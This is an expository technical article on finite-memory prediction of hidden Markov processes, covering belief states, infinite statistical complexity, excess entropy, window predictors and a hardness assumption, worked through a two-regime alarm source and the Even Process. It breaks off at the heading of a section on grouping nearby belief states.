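# Finite-Memory Prediction of Processes with Infinite Statistical Complexity

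## Why a simple source can need infinitely many predictive states

Finite-memory prediction is the problem of forecasting a random sequence with a device that has a limited number of internal states. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied sources now called hidden Markov models, and found that even when they have only a few hidden states, calculating how random their output is can require tracking infinitely many probability distributions over those states. Predicting the output can require tracking the same infinite set. A source with two internal states can therefore produce a sequence that no finite-state device can predict optimally, and the practical question is how close such a device can get.

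### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A stochastic process is an endless sequence of random symbols, … X₋₁ X₀ X₁ …, from one fixed alphabet. It is stationary if, for every word w, the probability that w begins at time t is the same for all t.

A hidden Markov model generates such a process using m hidden states. At each step, the current state i emits a visible symbol x with probability e(x|i), and the model then moves to state j with probability T(i→j). An observer sees only the symbols. Some authors attach the symbols to the moves instead of the states. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (Dębowski, 2012) treats the conventions as equivalent.

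*Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) describes an alarm whose rate depends on an unseen operating regime, either 0 or 1. The regime switches with probability 1/5 at each step, so regimes tend to persist. The alarm sounds (symbol 1) with probability 1/10 in regime 0 and 9/10 in regime 1, so each symbol is a good but fallible clue to the current regime. We call this the two-regime source.

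An observer who knows all these probabilities still cannot say which regime the source is in, only how likely each one is. That distribution over hidden states, given the symbols so far, is the belief state (the literature also says "mixed state"). Write b(i) for the probability that state i will emit the next symbol. When the symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule reweights each state by how well it explains x, and the switching probabilities then carry the result forward one step:

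b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) e(x|i) T(i→j) / Σᵢ b(i) e(x|i)

The denominator is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it. So the belief state determines the forecast and, together with the next symbol, the next belief state.

With two regimes a single number u, the probability that regime 1 emits the next symbol, describes the whole belief. The forecast is P(next symbol is 1) = 0.1 + 0.8u. If q is the probability of regime 1 once the new symbol is in, the possible switch turns q into 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The update is therefore one of two functions:

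after a 1: u′ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9u / (0.1 + 0.8u)

after a 0: u′ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1u / (0.9 − 0.8u)

### The two-regime source by hand

Before any symbols arrive the regimes are equally likely, so u = 1/2. Suppose the source now emits 1, 1, 0.

| Symbol | Its probability beforehand | Regime 1, given the symbol (q) | Belief for the next step (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
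| 1 | 0.692 | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.368 |

The second 1 moves the belief much less than the first did because the observer already expected it. The 0 is unexpected, so it moves the belief a long way. But the belief ends at 0.368, rather than the 0.26 that a 0 alone would have produced, because the two earlier 1s still affect it.

A long run of 1s moves u towards the value that the first function leaves unchanged. Setting u′ = u gives 0.8u² − 0.6u − 0.02 = 0, whose positive root is 0.782. By symmetry, a long run of 0s moves u towards 0.218. Both functions are increasing, so among all pasts that end in a 1, the highest belief comes from an unbroken run of 1s (0.782) and the lowest from a run of 0s with a single 1 at the end (0.629). The belief therefore lies between about 0.63 and 0.78 after a 1 and between about 0.22 and 0.37 after a 0, and these intervals do not overlap.

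Because of that gap, two different infinite pasts always lead to different beliefs. Just after the most recent symbol where the pasts differ, one belief was in the upper interval and the other in the lower. Both pasts contain the same symbols from then on, so both beliefs were updated by the same increasing functions in the same order. An increasing function never maps two different numbers to the same value, so the beliefs still differ, however long ago the pasts last differed.

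Each infinite past has a well-defined belief here, because every update shrinks the distance between any two beliefs to at most 0.8 of its previous value, so the effect of the starting guess goes to zero. There are uncountably many infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and therefore uncountably many beliefs.

Sorting pasts by their last symbol places the predictive states in two intervals with a gap between them. Sorting by the last two symbols gives four intervals: about 0.218–0.237 after 00, 0.295–0.371 after 10, 0.629–0.705 after 01, and 0.763–0.782 after 11. Each further symbol splits every remaining interval into two, again with a gap between them. The slopes of the two update functions add up to less than 0.9 everywhere in the range, so the total length of the intervals falls by at least a tenth at each stage and goes to zero. The predictive states therefore form a Cantor set, which has uncountably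 many points but contains no interval, and only a fractal dimension can usefully measure its size.

### Causal states and statistical complexity

Different beliefs need not mean different predictions. What an ideal predictor has to store is whatever makes a difference to the future, and computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science, has a name for exactly that. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next:

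P(future | past) = P(future | past′), for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the most economical basis for exact prediction. Any other way of sorting pasts that predicts as well needs at least as much memory. They measured memory by entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a random outcome. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity:

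C = − Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over the causal states s.

If a process has two equally likely causal states, C is one bit.

Counting beliefs can badly overstate C. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give a two-state machine whose beliefs also fill a Cantor set, yet those beliefs all assign the same probabilities to the next symbol. The output is a fair coin, and one causal state is enough. Jurgens and Crutchfield regard such cases as rare and easy to detect by checking whether distinct beliefs ever give identical forecasts. For the two-regime source, the forecast 0.1 + 0.8u rises with u, so different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next symbol, and each infinite past is its own causal state.

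An observer who has the exact belief can recover the last symbol from the interval the belief is in, then the symbol before it, and so on back indefinitely. The causal state therefore has at least as much entropy as the last L symbols, for every L. Feng and Meng point out that no symbol of this source ever has a conditional probability above 0.74, so no word of length L has a probability above 0.74^L. The entropy of L symbols is then at least 0.43 × L bits. Since L can be arbitrarily large, the statistical complexity C is infinite.

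The source needs only one bit of memory because it makes its own random choices, which are hidden from the predictor. From regime 0, it can emit a 1 and then either switch regimes or stay, so the symbols do not determine the hidden path. A machine is called unifilar if its current state and the next symbol always determine its next state, and exact prediction requires such a machine. The belief states form a unifilar machine by construction, but there can be infinitely many of them.

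### Entropy rate and excess entropy

An infinite C suggests a process with a very rich past. Two further quantities show how little of that past matters here.

The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the entire past is known. With h(L) for the average entropy of the next symbol given the last L symbols,

h = lim h(L), as L grows.

The entropy of a block of L symbols, divided by L, also converges to h. Because an observer cannot see the hidden regime, h has to be computed from the observer's beliefs about it. Averaging the uncertainty of each regime's output instead gives 0.469 bits per symbol for the two-regime source, the entropy of a 1-in-10 event, which is far too low.

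With no past, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so h(0) = 1 bit. After one symbol, the next one repeats it with probability 0.692, so h(1) = 0.8909 bits. When the last two symbols agree, which happens 69.2 per cent of the time, the next symbol repeats them with probability 0.722. When they differ, it repeats the more recent one with probability 0.625. Averaging the entropies of these two cases, weighted by how often each occurs, gives h(2) = 0.8841 bits. A third symbol lowers this to 0.8835 bits, and further symbols barely change it, so the entropy rate is also about 0.8835 bits.

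The excess entropy is the information that the whole past carries about the whole future, I[past; future]. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, write it as a sum of gaps:

E = [h(0) − h] + [h(1) − h] + [h(2) − h] + …

Each term is the extra uncertainty about the next symbol when an observer has seen only the previous L symbols instead of the whole past. For the two-regime source, the first three terms are about 0.1165, 0.0074 and 0.0007 bits, and the rest add up to less than 0.0001. The total, about 0.125 bits, is all the information the infinite past provides about the infinite future.

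E cannot exceed C. The causal state is a function of the past and contains all the information the past has about the future, so it must hold at least E bits. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) repeats the inequality and adds that even the best classical model generally has to store more than E. The difference C − E is called the crypticity of the process. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) write that hidden Markov processes typically have finite E but divergent C, and therefore divergent crypticity. To give an intuition, they describe a process that looks almost like independent coin tosses but has faint correlations over very long ranges. An exact predictor must store those correlations even though they barely improve the forecast.

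The excess entropy also has a ceiling that involves no prediction at all. In any hidden Markov model the past can influence the future only through the present hidden state. Information cannot grow as it passes through an intermediate variable (the data processing inequality), so E is at most the entropy of that state. A variable with m possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ m bits. Hence

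E ≤ log₂ m for every model with m hidden states.

The two-regime source has m = 2, which gives E ≤ 1 bit. Dębowski's slightly sharper version bounds E by the information that one hidden state carries about the next. Here that is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, where 0.722 is the entropy of a 1-in-5 switch. Several models can produce the same process, and *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* (2011) defines generative complexity as the infimum of the hidden state's entropy over all of them. Generative complexity also bounds E from above. For the two-regime source, the information available for prediction is an eighth of a bit and one bit is enough to generate the sequence, but exact prediction takes infinitely many bits.

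The size of this gap suggests that finite approximations will do well. If two observers start from u = 1/2 and one sees 0111 while the other sees 1111, their beliefs end at 0.7804 and 0.7819, and their probabilities for another 1 are 0.7243 and 0.7255. Exact prediction requires a memory that distinguishes these two cases and every closer pair after them, but merging these two loses almost no accuracy. Even a device with a single state, which remembers nothing, loses only E = 0.125 bits of information about the entire future. The information that the last L symbols carry about the future approaches E as L grows, so for any positive tolerance, some finite memory loses less than that. This argument requires E to be finite but does not depend on C.

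### Three cases

Processes fall into three groups according to what exact prediction demands.

Some simple sources have finitely many causal states. The two-regime source has only two if the alarm is perfectly reliable, because each symbol then reveals the regime and an observer needs to remember only the last one. In that case C, the memory needed for exact prediction, is exactly one bit, and E, the information the past gives about the future, is 0.278 bits. An error rate of 1/10 cuts E by more than half and makes C infinite. Feng and Meng's calculation shows that the two belief intervals remain separate for every error rate strictly between 0 and the switching probability of 1/5, so even an error rate of one in a million would make C infinite. Statistical complexity can therefore jump when the source changes in ways that are almost undetectable in data, which is a good reason not to use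 an infinite value to judge how hard the process is to predict approximately.

Other processes have infinitely many causal states but finite statistical complexity. This can happen when the states form a countable list and the later ones are rare enough. For example, some symbol may reveal the hidden state, so the observer only has to count the steps since that symbol last appeared. If the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their entropy, which is the statistical complexity, is 2 bits.

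In the remaining group, C is infinite. The two-regime source belongs here because its causal states are uncountable and none has positive probability. Marzen and Crutchfield describe infinite statistical complexity as more typical of finite-state hidden Markov models than finite complexity. A countable set of states can also have infinite entropy if their probabilities shrink too slowly. Dębowski achieves this with probabilities proportional to 1/(n (log n)^α), where 1 < α ≤ 2.

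Slow lists of this sort can also make the excess entropy infinite. *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) constructs two such processes over a finite alphabet. The argument for finite approximation fails for these processes, because a memory with K states carries at most log₂ K bits about the future and so misses an infinite amount for every K. A source with m hidden states has an excess entropy of at most log₂ m, so no source with finitely many hidden states can have infinite excess entropy.

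## How memory and predictive loss are measured

A memory with K states carries at most log₂ K bits about the future, but this limit does not determine how well a particular memory predicts. Comparing predictors requires a measure of memory and a measure of loss. Researchers use several of each, and two measures can rank the same pair of predictors in opposite orders.

### Three measures of memory

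The stored state R depends on the past, perhaps with some added randomness, and is the predictor's only access to the past. Feng and Meng count as memory only what a machine keeps between one symbol and the next, including any stored list of recent symbols. They don't count the source's probabilities and the update rules, which belong to the machine's design, or temporary working memory used during a forecast.

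The most direct measure of memory is the number of states, K. A machine with K states needs log₂ K bits to store its current state, rounded up to a whole number if it uses binary cells.

The entropy of the stored state, H[R], applies the formula for statistical complexity to the machine's own states, so it depends on how often the machine is in each state as well as how many states it has. It equals log₂ K when all K states are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. Entropy and number of states can therefore rank two machines differently. A four-state machine that spends 97 per cent of its time in one state and 1 per cent in each of the others needs 2 bits of storage but has an entropy of 0.24 bits. A two-state machine that divides its time equally between its states needs 1 bit of storage and has an entropy of 1 bit.

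The entropy H[R] is the right measure of memory when many independent copies of a machine share one store. A joint code can give short labels to the common combinations of states, so N copies need about N × H[R] bits when N is large. A single machine must have room for any of its K states, even the rarest. Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, treat log₂ K as the requirement for a single use and H[R] as the rate over many uses.

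Ghafari, Tischler and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the distinction experimentally in *Single-shot quantum memory advantage in the simulation of stochastic processes*. Their process has three causal states, so a single classical simulator needs log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of memory. They encoded the three states in the polarisation of one photon, which is a two-level system. Earlier quantum simulators had reduced only the entropy, which saves memory only when many simulations run in parallel.

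The third measure is the information that the stored state carries about the past:

I[past; R] = H[R] − H[R | past].

The last term is the uncertainty about R that remains given the whole past. It is zero if the past determines R, and positive if the machine uses random numbers to choose its state. Suppose a machine stores the last symbol of the two-regime source but flips it with probability 1/10. The stored bit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so K is 2 and H[R] is 1 bit, but I[past; R] is only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The flipping does not help a single machine, which still needs one bit of memory, and it lowers the chance that the next symbol matches the stored one from 0.692 to 0.654.

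In general, then,

I[past; R] ≤ H[R] ≤ log₂ K.

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, use the information to measure communication and the entropy to measure representation. In the communication setting, a sender knows the past, a receiver needs a sample of R, and both can see the same random numbers. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) proves that an average message of I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 bits is then enough. If the sender handles N independent copies together, the information is N × I, and the extra terms become negligible per copy as N grows. For a single copy with I = 0.531, however, they raise the guarantee to 6.1 bits, even though the stored state fits in one bit. Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, found that a quantity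 called functional information gives the minimum average message length for a single copy to within 1.45 bits. A predictor that had to remember the shared random numbers would need memory for those too.

I[past; R] is still useful because it is the smallest of the three measures, so a lower bound on the information needed for a given accuracy is also a lower bound on H[R] and log₂ K. The optimal trade-off curve, treated later, relies on this. However, a small I[past; R] does not guarantee that a small machine exists.

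### Average accuracy on the next symbol

If a forecast gave probability q to the symbol that then appeared, its log loss is −log₂ q bits. A predictor that knows the entire past has an average log loss of h, the entropy rate. One that knows only R can do no better than H[X₁ | R], where X₁ is the next symbol. The difference is the one-step excess loss:

H[X₁ | R] − h = I[X₁; past | R].

The right-hand side is the information that the past adds about the next symbol once R is known. The two sides are equal because R adds nothing once the whole past is known, so H[X₁ | past, R] = h. This is the loss to use for questions about average next-symbol accuracy. Computing it requires h. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) note in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* that no finite formula for h exists in general, so it usually has to be approximated numerically.

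The formula assumes that the predictor makes the best possible use of R. To describe a predictor that does not, one needs the relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], which is the average extra log loss from forecasting with Q when the true probabilities are P. Feng and Meng show that the excess loss of any forecaster is a sum of two parts:

excess loss = I[X₁; past | R] + average D(best forecast given R ‖ forecast issued).

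Neither part can be negative. Only a better memory can reduce the first part, while better forecasts from the same memory reduce the second.

### One forecast of the whole future

Lost future information applies the same idea to everything that comes next:

I[past; future | R] = E − I[R; future].

The lost future information, I[past; future | R], equals E − I[R; future]. This follows from expanding the information that the past and R together carry about the future in two ways. Taking the past first gives E, because R adds nothing once the past is known. Taking R first gives I[R; future] + I[past; future | R]. Since I[R; future] cannot be negative, the lost future information is at most E, and it reaches E when R carries no information about the future. As Marzen and Crutchfield (2018) point out in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, it also equals the average relative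 entropy between the law of the future given the past and its law given R. It therefore measures how much worse a single forecast is, over any horizon, when the forecaster has R instead of the whole past.

The chain rule splits it by future symbol:

I[past; future | R] = I[past; X₁ | R] + I[past; X₂ | R, X₁] + I[past; X₃ | R, X₁, X₂] + …

The opening term is the one-step excess loss, and no term is negative, so

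one-step excess loss ≤ lost future information ≤ E.

Each later term assumes that the forecaster knows R and every symbol since. Lost future information therefore describes a memory that discards part of the past once and then keeps every later symbol, which no finite machine can do for long. It also gives no useful scale when E is infinite. For such processes, Marzen and Crutchfield suggest a one-step loss, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the alphabet size.

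### Long simulations

A recursive predictor computes each new state from its present state and the new symbol. It can generate a sequence by drawing a symbol from its own forecast, updating its state and repeating. Its total forecast loss over T symbols is the relative entropy D(P‖Q) averaged over pasts, where P is the true distribution of the next T symbols given the past and Q is the distribution that the predictor generates.

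Both laws give a word a probability that is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log₂ [P(x₁…x_T | past) / Q(x₁…x_T)] = Σₜ log₂ [P(xₜ | past, x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | Rₜ₋₁)]

Here Rₜ₋₁ is the machine's state after t − 1 of the new symbols. Averaging each term over the source's sequences gives the one-step excess loss at that step. The total is therefore the sum of these T losses, or T times the one-step loss if it is the same at every step. Because the averages use real sequences, an experimenter who knows the source can measure the total by feeding the machine real data, without having it generate sequences.

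The total also splits into a part due to the memory at the start and a part due to the way the machine forecasts from it:

total forecast loss = I[past; next T symbols | R] + average D(best T-symbol forecast given R ‖ the machine's forecast).

The memory part never exceeds the lost future information, so it is at most E for any T. Any growth beyond E comes from the other part, because the machine discards information at every step. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the one-step loss must shrink in proportion to 1/T. For sources like the two-regime source, the required memory therefore grows with T, as a later section shows.

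### Guarantees for every past

An average can hide large errors after rare pasts. Feng and Meng also use a worst-case log-probability error, the smallest ε for which

e^(−ε) ≤ Q(B) / P(B | past) ≤ e^ε

holds after every possible past and for every future event B. The logarithms are natural here, and an ε of 0.1 means that every forecast probability is within about 10 per cent of the true one. This is the appropriate measure when someone may ask about an unlikely event, such as 50 steps without an alarm, after an unlikely history.

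A worst-case guarantee also bounds the average loss. If it covers all events in the next T symbols, the log ratio is at most ε for every word, so the total forecast loss is at most ε nats, or 1.44ε bits. A small average loss gives no comparable guarantee for individual pasts.

### One bit of memory in the two-regime source

The smallest useful memory for the two-regime source stores only the last symbol. Its best forecast is that the next symbol repeats the stored one with probability 0.692. The table compares it with a one-state machine that always forecasts 1/2.

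| Measure | No memory | Last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| States K | 1 | 2 |
| log₂ K = H[R] = I[past; R] | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Average log loss | 1 bit | 0.8909 bits |
| One-step excess loss | 0.1165 bits | 0.0074 bits |
| Lost future information | 0.125 bits | 0.0082 bits |
| Total forecast loss, T = 100 | 11.7 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Worst-case log error, next symbol only | 0.60 | 0.25 |

No predictor can improve on the memoryless machine by more than 0.1165 bits per symbol. One bit of memory gains 0.1091 bits, about 94 per cent of that, so any further memory can gain at most 0.0074 bits per symbol. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by relative entropy, the root-mean-square error in the one-bit machine's forecast probability is at most about 5 percentage points. The actual error is about 4.7 points.

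These numbers depend on using the bit well. Forecasting a repeat with probability 0.9 because the alarm is 90 per cent reliable ignores the alarm's chance of error on the next step and the regime's chance of switching. This forecast has an average log loss of 1.128 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from a 50/50 forecast. Of the excess loss, only 0.0074 bits come from the limited memory, and the other 0.2375 come from the overconfident forecast.

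At T = 100, the total forecast loss is 90 times the lost future information, although both are measured for the same stored bit. The last symbol carries 0.1165 of the 0.125 bits that the whole past has about the future, so storing only that symbol loses little information. The machine's total forecast loss is much larger because it also keeps only one symbol at each later step. After a 1, regime 1 emits the next symbol with probability 0.74, so a simulator can avoid this extra loss by drawing a regime once with that probability and then running the source's own hidden dynamics. The simulator reproduces the best forecast that the bit allows, and its total loss stays below 0.0082 bits for every T.

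The largest errors follow a long run of 0s with a single 1 at the end. The true probability of a 0 is then close to 0.397, but the machine forecasts 0.308, as it does after every 1. Raising that forecast to 0.330 would cut the worst-case error for the next symbol from 0.25 to 0.18 but increase the one-step excess loss from 0.0074 to 0.0090 bits. The best forecast from a given memory therefore depends on the chosen loss.

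The worst-case error of the symbol-by-symbol machine grows with the length of the event. After a long run of 1s, the true probability of another 1 is 0.7256 at every step, while the machine assigns 0.692. The ratio is only 1.05 for one symbol, but it compounds, so the machine assigns a further run of 100 1s about 1/114 of its true probability.

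## Remembering only the last few symbols

A window predictor stores the last L symbols and forecasts the next symbol with its true probabilities given those L. When a symbol arrives, the predictor drops the oldest one and adds the new one. The machine that stored one symbol of the two-regime source is the smallest useful window predictor, with L = 1.

A predictor that remembers the last L symbols has one memory state for each word of length L that the source can emit. The number of states, K, grows roughly as 2^(h₀L), where h₀ is the topological entropy rate. The two-regime source can emit every string of 0s and 1s, so K = 2^L and h₀ = 1 bit per symbol. If a source never emits certain words, its h₀ is below the maximum for its alphabet.

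The entropy of the window is h(0) + h(1) + … + h(L−1), which approaches E + hL for long windows. Storing a long window therefore takes about h₀L bits in a single machine, and about hL bits per copy when many machines share one store.

### A bound that ignores mixing time

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that, when prediction is judged by average loss, the required window length need not depend on the mixing time, which is how long the source takes to forget its starting state. For a stationary source, the proof takes a few lines.

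A window of length L has a one-step excess loss of h(L) − h. These are the same gaps that add up, over all lengths from 0 upwards, to the excess entropy E. No gap is larger than the one before it, because a longer window contains the shorter one and extra information cannot raise the average uncertainty. Each of the first L + 1 gaps is therefore at least h(L) − h, and together they come to at most E. Hence

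h(L) − h ≤ E / (L + 1).

A window of E/δ symbols has a loss below δ. For a source with m hidden states, E is at most log₂ m, so (log₂ m)/δ symbols are enough for every such source. For two hidden states and a target loss of 0.01 bits, that is 100 symbols. By Pinsker's inequality, a loss of 0.01 bits means the forecast probability of any event is off by at most about 6 percentage points on average.

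Intuitively, if a forecast from the window is much worse than a forecast from the whole past, the next symbol must carry information about the older past, and that symbol then enters the window. The future carries only E bits of information about the past, so the window's forecasts cannot stay much worse for long.

One source that never mixes has 1,024 hidden states in a ring. It moves one place round the ring at each step and repeats the same binary sequence of length 1,024. Its position thousands of steps ago determines every later symbol, but E is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols has a loss of at most 0.1 bits. If the sequence looks random, about 20 symbols will usually identify the position, and forecasts from then on are perfect.

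Sharan and colleagues also cover sources whose statistics change over time. They divide time into blocks of length L, so at every step the window reaches back at least to the start of the current block. The losses within a block then add up to at most the information that the past before the block carries about the future. The average loss is therefore at most I/L, where I is the past-future information averaged over time.

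No general bound of this kind can be much better. Suppose a source emits 990 fair coin tosses, repeats the first 10 of them, and then starts again, and that the predictor always knows its place in the cycle. A predictor that remembers the first 10 tosses can predict the repeats with certainty, but a window of the last 989 symbols never includes the toss being repeated. A predictor limited to that window therefore loses one bit on 10 steps in every 1,000, or 0.01 bits per symbol. Here I is 9.9 bits, so the bound is 9.9/989, which is also about 0.01.

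Other losses can require longer windows. Sharan and colleagues show that some sources need a window of order (log m)/δ² to bring the rate of wrong guesses within δ of the best possible rate. Their example is again a ring of hidden states, but each state now emits its label with a probability only slightly above 1/2. A short noisy string then resembles many stretches of the ring, so the observer cannot tell which one produced it.

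They also see their theorem partly as a criticism of average loss. A predictor that uses only the last few symbols can score well on average and still fail on the few steps where the distant past matters, such as the end of a story.

### The data a window needs, and a hardness assumption

A window predictor has a separate forecast for each word, and an alphabet of A symbols allows up to A^L words. Sharan and colleagues prove that simple counting in one long sequence works, but the sequence has to be about A^(c·log m/δ) symbols long for some constant c. A hidden Markov model has only about m² + mA parameters, and for any fixed accuracy, a learner with unlimited computation could predict from a number of samples of that order. Sharan and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm could also avoid needing exponentially many samples.

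Their answer is no, under an assumption about constraint satisfaction problems. They build a source around a secret assignment of true or false to v variables. Its alphabet has 2v characters, one for each variable and one for each negation. In each cycle the source emits k random characters, looks up their truth values under the secret assignment, and then emits several check bits, each the parity of some of those values. Occasionally it emits random bits in place of the check bits. The hidden states only have to track the running parities, so their number depends on k and the number of check bits, not on v. To predict the check bits, a learner has to learn something about the assignment.

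The assumption is that every polynomial-time algorithm needs about v^(r/2) clauses to distinguish clauses generated from a secret assignment, with some noise, from purely random ones. Here r measures how well the secret is hidden. It is the largest number such that any r − 1 of the truth values in a clause can look like independent coin tosses. By choosing the parities from a good error-correcting code, Sharan and colleagues make r proportional to k. They then tune k and the number of check bits so that any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the alphabet size needs A^(c′·log m/δ) symbols, for some smaller constant c′. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can improve on counting words except in the constant in the exponent.

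The 2026 results in complexity theory do not refute this assumption, though they weaken one kind of argument for it. In October, two AI-generated proofs refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a basic constraint problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time about 2^(c·v·log log v/√(log v)). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives a subexponential method. Both running times are far above any polynomial, and the hardness theorem restricts only algorithms that are polynomial in the alphabet size.

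A more important result came in July, when *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the general conjecture behind the low-degree method. That method treats a problem as probably hard if no simple polynomial statistic can separate structured data from random data. Mao constructed random graphs in which every small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, and showed that a matrix-rank test still separates them from truly random graphs, even after a small fixed share of the edges has been randomised. These graphs are not planted constraint problems, so they do not refute the assumption. But Sharan and colleagues also hid the structure of their source behind noise and small groups of values that look random, and Mao's example shows that these two features do not guarantee hardness.

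The more direct evidence still holds. Chan, d'Orsi and Xu (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals*, studied sum-of-squares programs, a powerful family of convex optimisation methods, on random constraint problems. Programs with a fixed size parameter succeed once there are about v^(r/2) constraints. With substantially fewer, the parameter must grow as a power of v, so the running time is more than polynomial. These limits are proved without assuming the exponential time hypothesis, but they apply only to this family of methods.

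Hsieh, Lin and Manohar give an algorithm that takes more time to solve planted problems with fewer clauses. With a parameter ℓ, it runs in time v^O(ℓ) and needs roughly v·(v/ℓ)^(k/2−1)·log v clauses of length k. Reducing the number of clauses by a power of v requires ℓ to be a power of v, so the running time is no longer polynomial, as one would expect under the assumption.

For small alphabets, Sharan and colleagues instead assume that parity functions are hard to learn from noisy examples. The best algorithm they cite for parities on k bits takes about 2^(k/log k) steps, slightly less than exponential, so this version of the lower bound is somewhat weaker.

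### When the loss falls exponentially

The bound E/(L + 1) covers every source and is very pessimistic for the two-regime source. The values of h(0), h(1) and h(2) follow from the beliefs worked out earlier. For h(3), the eight possible windows fall into four pairs that differ only by swapping 0 and 1:

| Last three symbols | Probability of the pair | Chance that the latest symbol repeats | Entropy of the next symbol |
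|---|---|---|---|
| 111 or 000 | 0.4996 | 0.725 | 0.848 bits |
| 110 or 001 | 0.1924 | 0.606 | 0.967 bits |
| 101 or 010 | 0.1156 | 0.656 | 0.928 bits |
| 100 or 011 | 0.1924 | 0.714 | 0.864 bits |

The weighted average is 0.8835 bits. The losses then compare with the bound as follows, in bits.

| L | Words K | Entropy of the window | h(L) | One-step excess loss | Bound E/(L + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
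| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1165 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8909 | 0.0074 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.891 | 0.8841 | 0.0007 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.775 | 0.8835 | 0.00005 | 0.031 |

Remembering one symbol is enough to bring the loss below 0.01 bits. The general guarantee for two hidden states gives 100 symbols for this threshold, and the bound with the true E gives 12. Beyond the first few symbols, each extra one divides the loss by roughly twelve.

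Exponential decline is the general rule for sources with finitely many hidden states. Marzen and Crutchfield write the lost future information d of a long window as proportional to e^(−λL), and the one-step loss falls at the same rate λ. Reaching a given d therefore takes about (1/λ) log(1/d) symbols. Putting that length into the two measures of memory gives

K ~ (1/d)^(h₀/λ) and H[R] ≈ (h/λ) log(1/d),

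with h₀, h and λ in the same units. The number of states grows as a power of the required accuracy, and their entropy grows only as its logarithm. For the two-regime source h₀/λ is about 0.28, so reducing d a thousandfold multiplies the number of states by about seven.

The exponential law is consistent with the coin-toss example, in which a window of 989 symbols is no better than none. The law applies to one fixed source as L grows, and it does not specify how soon the decline starts or how fast it is.

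### The Even Process

The Even Process shows how slow the decline can be even for a source that is easy to predict exactly. It has two states, A and B. From A, it emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The number of 1s between two 0s is therefore always even. Once an observer has seen a 0, they can track the state from then on by whether the number of 1s since that 0 is odd or even, so there are only two causal states. Both C and E are 0.918 bits.

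A window predictor handles this badly. If the window contains a 0, it reveals the state. If it contains only 1s, the parity depends on symbols that the machine has dropped. After an even number L of 1s, an observer's belief about the state is the same as before the window, so the machine loses all of E. This happens with probability 2^(−L/2), so the average loss of future information is E × 2^(−L/2). A window of eight symbols has 88 possible words, yet it loses a sixteenth of E, while a two-state machine keeps all of it. The exponent h₀/λ is about 1.4, five times the value for the two-regime source, even though that source has infinite statistical complexity and this one has less than a bit.

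The problem is worse for methods that start from a table of past words against future words, because such a table truncates both the past and the future. Marzen and Crutchfield say that capturing 90 per cent of E takes about eight symbols on each side. The exact shares are 88 per cent for eight and 91 per cent for nine. Even with eight, someone working from data has to estimate the probabilities of about 4,000 possible words of length 16. Earlier calculations with three past symbols and two future ones captured less than a third of E.

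Marzen and Crutchfield relate λ to the spectral gap γ of the matrix that governs transitions between belief states by λ = log[1/(1 − γ)]. The gap is the fraction by which the slowest-fading correlation shrinks at each step. It is about 0.3 for the Even Process, but changing the process's one free probability can bring the gap, and therefore λ, arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose A emits a 1 with probability 0.99 instead of 1/2. Long runs of 1s are now common, and a window of even length L contains only 1s with probability 0.99^(L/2). Capturing 90 per cent of E takes about 460 symbols, and the source can emit about 2^320 words of that length. Exact prediction still requires two states, which a machine can find by grouping pasts by the beliefs they lead to instead of by their recent symbols.

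The bound of Sharan and colleagues holds here too, but this has little to do with good prediction. E is now almost exactly one bit, and the losses of all window lengths must still add up to it. Because the losses decline slowly, that bit is spread over hundreds of lengths, and each loss is small from the start. Even a machine with no memory loses only 0.005 bits per symbol, because a 0 is rare in every state. But it cannot tell when a 0 has a 1 per cent chance and when a 0 is impossible, and neither can a window predictor after a long run of 1s.

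## Grouping nearby belief states

Marzen and Crutchfield proposed grouping pasts by the belief states they lead to instead of by their last few symbols. Nearby belief states give nearly the same forecasts, whatever symbols produced them.

### Storing a box instead of a belief

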